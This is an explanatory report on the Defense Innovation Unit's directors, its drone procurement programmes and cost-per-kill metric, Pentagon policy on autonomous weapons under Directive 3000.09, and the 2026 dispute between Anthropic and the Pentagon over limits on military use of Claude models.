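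DIU also kept working on swarms. In 2025 DIU, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy launched a $100 million prize contest for software to understand, task and coordinate autonomous systems. West told Congress in May 2026 that this was the department's largest prize contest, but he did not name a winner. The contest suggests that the 2024 contracts had not given the Pentagon what it needed.

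### The Drone Dominance Program

The Drone Dominance Program, which DIU helps run, depends much less on software. It buys one-way attack drones, and West told DefenseScoop (*DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’*) that it focuses on first-person-view drones, the type that causes most casualties in Ukraine. A pilot steers the drone into its target using the picture from its camera, though some models may have software that helps.

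The programme began in February 2026 with $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months. It has four rounds of competition, called Gauntlets, in which experienced military operators test the drones and choose the ones they want. Companies are expected to offer better drones in each round, in larger numbers and at lower prices.

The Pentagon wanted thousands of drones from the eleven companies that won places in the first Gauntlet, which ended in March. By mid-June it had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the armed services, according to *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026). That is more than Replicator is known to have delivered in two years, though most of its systems were more complex.

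In August, Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that a lack of parts had delayed the winners' deliveries. Kumar had predicted something like this a year earlier. She said Replicator's quantities had been too small to test the supply chain properly, and that the Pentagon would discover the chain's limits only by ordering hundreds of thousands of drones. Allen was especially worried about batteries, because almost all the critical minerals in them are processed in China and Malaysia.

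For the second Gauntlet, 49 companies brought 79 types of drone to a qualifying round in Michigan in June. They flew long-range strikes and close-quarters assaults, according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). Nineteen companies advanced to the main event, including the Ukrainian maker General Cherry, according to sUAS News' *Ukrainian company General Cherry advances to the second stage* (2026).

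In September, the Pentagon announced the winners of the latest Gauntlet in its Drone Dominance Program and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Neros and Perennial Autonomy scored highest (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). The delivery figure from June is far smaller than the planned purchase.

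DefenseScoop put the programme's eventual total at "hundreds of thousands" of drones. If all of the $1.1 billion is spent on drones, the average price would be $5,500 for 200,000 drones or about $3,700 for 300,000. Allen put the price of a first-person-view drone in Ukraine at about $1,000.

### Cost per kill

West wants to judge DIU's work partly by "cost per kill", the amount the military spends per enemy killed or target destroyed. He argues that US forces win every engagement but often lose on cost.

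The average cost of a kill is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. Allen said a chip that could pick out a weak point on a tank, such as its track, would add about $1,000 to the cost of a $1,000 drone. As an illustration, if a human pilot succeeds once in five attempts, a kill takes five drones on average and costs $5,000. A drone with the chip costs $2,000, so it has to succeed twice in five attempts to match the pilot. At three in five, the cost of a kill falls to about $3,300. Allen expected such chips to get much cheaper within two years, and then even a small gain in accuracy would justify their cost.

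*Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon has separate suppliers for the explosive, so the price of the drone may not include it. An expensive explosive makes the chip more attractive, since every miss wastes the explosive too. If the explosive cost $1,000, a kill by the human pilot would cost $10,000, and the drone with the chip would only have to succeed three times in ten to match that. This calculation also leaves out training, pilots' time and the harm done when a drone hits the wrong target. An office that judges itself by cost per kill has a financial reason to let software do more of the aiming.

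West's reorganisation of July 2026 followed the same priorities. Beck's seven portfolios were AI, autonomy, cyber, energy, human systems, space and emerging technology. West replaced them with three:

- drones and autonomous warfare, including defence against drones
- "kill webs", the satellites, sensors, networks and command systems that connect forces to their targets
- "10x" technologies, which should bring very large improvements in price, speed or capability

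West said that AI "becomes a key horizontal, infused into all parts of the business", and that DIU would still run special projects with the newest commercial AI. Under Beck, DIU had bought AI largely unrelated to drones, such as Thunderforge, a generative AI system to help headquarters draw up operational plans. Spreading AI across the office could put more of it into every project, but it also means that no portfolio director has AI as their main job.

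West promised to publish "scorecards" on how fast DIU signs contracts, what it fields and how much it cuts costs. Publishing them regularly would partly answer GAO's complaint that DIU could not tell whether it was succeeding.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. He called the one-year effort to set it up Project Agincourt. West left DIU to run the project. Vincent reported that West also took charge of a new Pentagon office for buying unmanned systems.

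In a memo of 30 November, West and his chief operating officer, the Navy SEAL Max Strasiser, set 1 October 2027 as the deadline for the command to begin operating. They planned to consult Congress about its powers by the end of 2026 and to send President Trump a proposed commander by 7 January 2027, according to Vincent. A new command of this kind needs a law, but West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress did not pass one, the defence secretary could delegate his existing powers.

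It is not clear how much of the drone work will stay with DIU. Before West left, DIU was the new buying office's main contact with commercial companies, and he said DIU was ready to "run the drone dominance playbook" for other unmanned systems. But the buying office now has its own head of procurement, according to sources cited by Vincent (2026), in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*. Hegseth wants the office to build a repeatable way to buy drones, which is much the same job Hicks gave Replicator. The Pentagon has already moved both phases of Replicator out of DIU.

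## What have the directors said about AI in war?

DIU's directors have said far more about how quickly the military should buy AI than about what it should let AI do. The director does not set the rules for using weapons, and many of the relevant statements come from congressional hearings, where witnesses had only a few minutes to answer. George Duchak, the first director, appears not to have publicly stated a view on AI in war.

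### Must a person decide on each use of force?

Pentagon policy does not require it. Under Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, developers must design weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The judgement can come well before the attack. A commander who decides that any enemy radar in an area is a legitimate target, and launches a weapon that searches for radars, may have exercised enough judgement without seeing the radar it hits.

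The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Each weapon needs a second review before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive both reviews if the need is urgent.

Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected do not need this review, so a drone can steer itself over the last stretch to a tank its pilot picked out. If the drone looks for tanks and chooses one itself, three senior officials normally have to approve the design.

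The directive was still the department's core policy on autonomous weapons in May 2026, when Representative Sara Jacobs asked Emil Michael whether the Pentagon was thinking of weakening it. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had by then handed DIU over to West. He replied that the directive belonged to the policy office and that he was "not involved in any change right now", but would not promise that it would never change, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. His answer understated his own part, because as under secretary for research and engineering he was one of the three officials who approve new autonomous weapons before development. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised the directive since.

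Of the people who have led DIU, Travis Metz has spoken most directly about AI in war, though he did so seven months before he became acting director. On 5 March 2026, as manager of the Drone Dominance Program, he testified to senators alongside West, then a senior adviser on drones. Senator Jack Reed said large numbers of autonomous systems increased the chance of miscalculation. Metz replied that operators were "on the loop on this 100 percent of the time" and that Pentagon lawyers checked each step, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026).

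A person "in the loop" has to approve an attack before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. Metz therefore promised that people would supervise attacks, but not that they would approve each one. The difference hardly mattered yet for most of the drones he was buying, because a pilot flew them into the target. But some entries in the first competition already used automated target recognition for the last 100 metres, and Metz said the second competition would require companies to start building drones that did not need a pilot's constant control. West wanted to "plow in autonomy" by the second or third competition.

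Supervision also depends on a working radio link, which an enemy can jam, and jamming is one of the main reasons to give a drone autonomy. Metz planned to test the next drones with their communications and satellite navigation blocked. A drone can keep its pilot in control by unrolling a fibre-optic cable behind it, which nobody can jam. West told the House in May, as DIU's director, that the winner of the first competition had used one. He still wanted "a diversity of systems", some of which will presumably rely on software instead.

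Metz also said that companies might retrain the AI models in their drones every night or every week. This helps against an enemy who changes tactics just as fast, but the directive requires new testing after software changes, and Metz did not say how the testers would keep up.

The other directors have mostly stayed out of this argument. *Prepared Remarks by Douglas A. Beck* (2025), delivered to Congress while Beck was director, discusses Replicator's swarm software. *Prepared Remarks by Owen West* (2026) discusses replacing troops with robots. Neither mentions the directive or specifies who would have to authorise an attack. Under Michael Brown, DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines had left autonomous weapons to the directive.

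Senator Mark Kelly told the March hearing that this may not be enough, because the directive's wording does not necessarily require a human to be involved when a weapon selects or engages a target, and Congress has set no clear rules of its own. Major General Steven Marks, who runs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, answered that every weapon must comply with the law of armed conflict. Kelly was not sure that this law had addressed the question. Marks would not say in open session whether AI was helping to choose targets in the war with Iran.

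Opponents of autonomous weapons go further than Kelly. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, arguing that no machine should make life-and-death decisions. Neither better testing nor Metz's supervisors would resolve that objection, unless the supervisors made each decision themselves.

Jacobs raised a gap that may matter more in practice. The directive covers individual weapons but not the software that proposes targets to people, such as the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI command system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had just told the same hearing that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 340 a day. Many teams worked at once, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target. But human approval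 is only a formality if the person approving a target has no time to check it.

Stanley replied that the rules on lethal force were older than AI and still applied, and that the department viewed AI like any other technology. He argued that people and AI both make mistakes and that combining them leads to better decisions. He offered no error rates to support this, though it may be right. Meanwhile, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Asymmetric Edge* (2026), Michael was promoting AI at every level from logistics to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

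Those who think the Pentagon is too cautious see a danger in waiting for a human to approve an attack. They argue that if an enemy's drones can attack without a radio link and America's cannot, American troops will die because of a rule that the enemy ignores. West came close to this argument in March when he blamed "self-imposed restrictions and bureaucratic red tape" for the country's late start and repeated Hegseth's view that the major risk was risk aversion. But his main evidence was about price. He said the military had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a small drone that cost its adversaries about $500, a gap that Directive 3000.09 did not cause.

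At the May hearing, Representative Eugene Vindman read from an article in which David Petraeus, the retired general, wrote that the military was buying more drones without working out how to organise and command autonomous forces. West agreed that the services needed a joint doctrine and said he believed work on one was under way.

### Does competition with China justify moving fast?

Brown did the most to establish the case that China was a technological threat, and he did so before he ran DIU. In a study published in January 2018, he and Pavneet Singh traced Chinese money in American start-ups. According to a summary by Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, Chinese participation in venture deals rose from $300 million in 2010 to $11.52 billion in 2015, and Chinese investors took part in 16% of all deals in 2016. Investors can take part in a deal by supplying a small share of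 the money, so China's share of the total was probably lower. The study helped bring about the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, which gave the government more power to block such investments.

This was an argument for keeping technology from China, and Brown's later writing was mostly about endurance. In a 2020 Brookings paper, written while he was director, Brown, Singh and Eric Chewning called the rivalry a "superpower marathon" and argued for long-term investment in research and talent. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, written after he left office, Brown argued that the United States lacked the industrial base for a long war. Someone who accepts all of these arguments could still want the Pentagon to introduce autonomous weapons slowly and carefully.

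Raj Shah was also out of office when he and Christopher Kirchhoff, another of DIU's early leaders, published *Unit X* in 2024. The book is a history of DIU and a plea for the Pentagon to buy more from Silicon Valley. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, they write that US leaders are mostly continuing earlier programmes and budget trends, and call this "a strategy for losing a future war in China". Their argument is about spending, and its weakness is that new companies' products can also fail, as some of Replicator's did.

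Beck made the fullest case for speed in his testimony of May 2025, three months before he resigned. (The cover wrongly gives the year as 2024.) He said private companies were developing AI, autonomy and other critical technologies much faster than defence programmes could, and adversaries could buy much of the same technology. Ukraine had shown that some equipment needed updates within weeks or even days, or it might be obsolete before it was produced. Beck concluded that the Pentagon and Congress had to accept more "process risk, financial risk, and reputational risk" to avoid the worse risk of losing a war by moving too slowly.

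Beck does not appear to have named China in this testimony, although he wrote of deterring "our nation's competitors" and much of the work he described was for the US command in the Pacific. His argument is strong for software that plans routes or trains pilots, where a failure wastes money and causes some embarrassment, but it is weaker for weapons. His list of acceptable risks leaves out the chance that an untested system kills the wrong people, a risk that falls mainly on people other than the officials who accept it.

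West wrote in May 2026 that battlefield evidence had for 30 years supported the Pentagon's preference for expensive technology over mass production, but that adversaries had since learned to produce cheap weapons in bulk. He wanted DIU to concentrate on technology that gives overwhelming superiority, on cheap weapons that can scale quickly, and on tools that "substitute machines, fires, or electrons for troops in harm's way". He told the hearing that the military needed both expensive and cheap weapons.

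Keeping soldiers out of danger is probably the part of West's case with the widest appeal. Critics of remote warfare reply that a government may find it easier to start a war if it risks fewer of its own people, and that civilians on the other side are still in danger.

The drones that West and Metz were buying would also be a poor fit for a war with China. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked about the Pacific, Metz conceded that the distances there ruled out many of the first-person-view drones for many missions. He also did not expect American companies to match Chinese prices. The Pentagon was paying $5,000 a drone in the first round and hoped to get below $2,000, while Ukraine paid from about $500 to the low thousands, largely by using Chinese parts. The programme may still help against China by building up American factories, which was one of its stated aims. But the prices suggest that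 the United States will not win a contest with China to field the most cheap drones, since China makes most of the parts.

Several senators thought the Pentagon was still too slow. Jeanne Shaheen, just back from Odesa, said that Ukrainians changed their drones every two weeks while the Pentagon planned a competition every six months. Metz answered that the software would change much faster than the airframes. Richard Blumenthal asked whether West and Metz had been to Ukraine. West had last visited in 2018, and Metz had never been, although members of his team had. Blumenthal told him, "I don't know how you can run this program without having visited Ukraine". Blumenthal also wanted an effort on the scale of the nuclear programme or the space race.

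Reed's worry about miscalculation supports the opposite conclusion. If each side fields systems early for fear that the other will, both may end up with weapons they have not tested properly. None of the directors seems to have addressed this possibility publicly. Beck has continued to talk about competition since leaving office. He discussed how AI and hypersonic weapons could help the country catch up with China in the United States Studies Centre's *AI, hypersonics and the future of defence innovation with Doug Beck*.

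### May an AI company limit how the military uses its models?

The use of AI in war became a pressing issue in 2018, when Google employees protested their company's work on Project Maven. The Pentagon had started the project in 2017 to use AI to find objects in drone video, because analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan had spent 16-hour days watching footage for signs of a threat. Google supplied some of the AI. Several thousand employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in February 2025.

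Shah and Kirchhoff recount the protest in *Unit X*. The protest changed Google's conduct for some years but did not stop Maven. Other companies took over the work, and the project grew into the system that the military used in Iran. The usual practical objection to a company's refusal is that the Pentagon finds another supplier, perhaps one with fewer scruples.

According to Rev, West told Congress in May 2026 that only a decade earlier people had protested against links with the Pentagon and investors had shown no interest, but that defence technology was now "white-hot".

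Anthropic, unlike Google, wanted to keep working for the military. It asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restriction beyond the law, in line with the "any lawful use" wording Hegseth ordered for AI contracts in January 2026. Michael was still acting head of DIU when the dispute became public in February, but he spoke as the Pentagon's technology chief.

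Michael told CBS News that month that laws and Pentagon policies already restricted the uses Anthropic was worried about. He said the department had offered to acknowledge those restrictions in writing and that, at some level, a company had to trust the military. His position rested on the view that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to defend the country. He also worried that a model might refuse an instruction in the middle of an operation.

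Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a statement on 26 February that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but said current models were not reliable enough. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of a person's life.

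Michael's strongest claim is about democracy. If every supplier attached its own conditions, a few executives would be making policy on war, and a commander would have to know which uses were allowed for each model. His reliance on existing policy is less convincing. For autonomous weapons, that policy is mainly Directive 3000.09, which does not ban them and which the Pentagon can change without asking Congress. Three months later, Michael declined to promise that the directive would stay the same.

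Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because the models were unreliable, so his objection would lapse once they improved. That is a weakness for people who think a machine should never decide to kill, because Anthropic's condition would only delay such weapons.

At the May hearing, Representative Ro Khanna asked Michael about his former shares in Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and about the Pentagon's $200 million contract with xAI. Michael had sold the shares earlier that year for about five times their previous value. He said that another office had signed the contract before that office came under him, and that he had then recused himself from all xAI matters until he sold the shares. Khanna said he was satisfied. The questions did not cover decisions about xAI's competitors.

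The Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic and also designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

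That reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, since any company that updates its models can influence them. The government can reply that Anthropic had already said which uses it would resist. Both rulings concern how far the government may go in punishing a company that insists on conditions in a contract, not whether the company may include them.

Michael told the House in May that the Pentagon had signed agreements with "virtually all" the leading American AI companies to put their models on classified networks, so it had alternatives. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.
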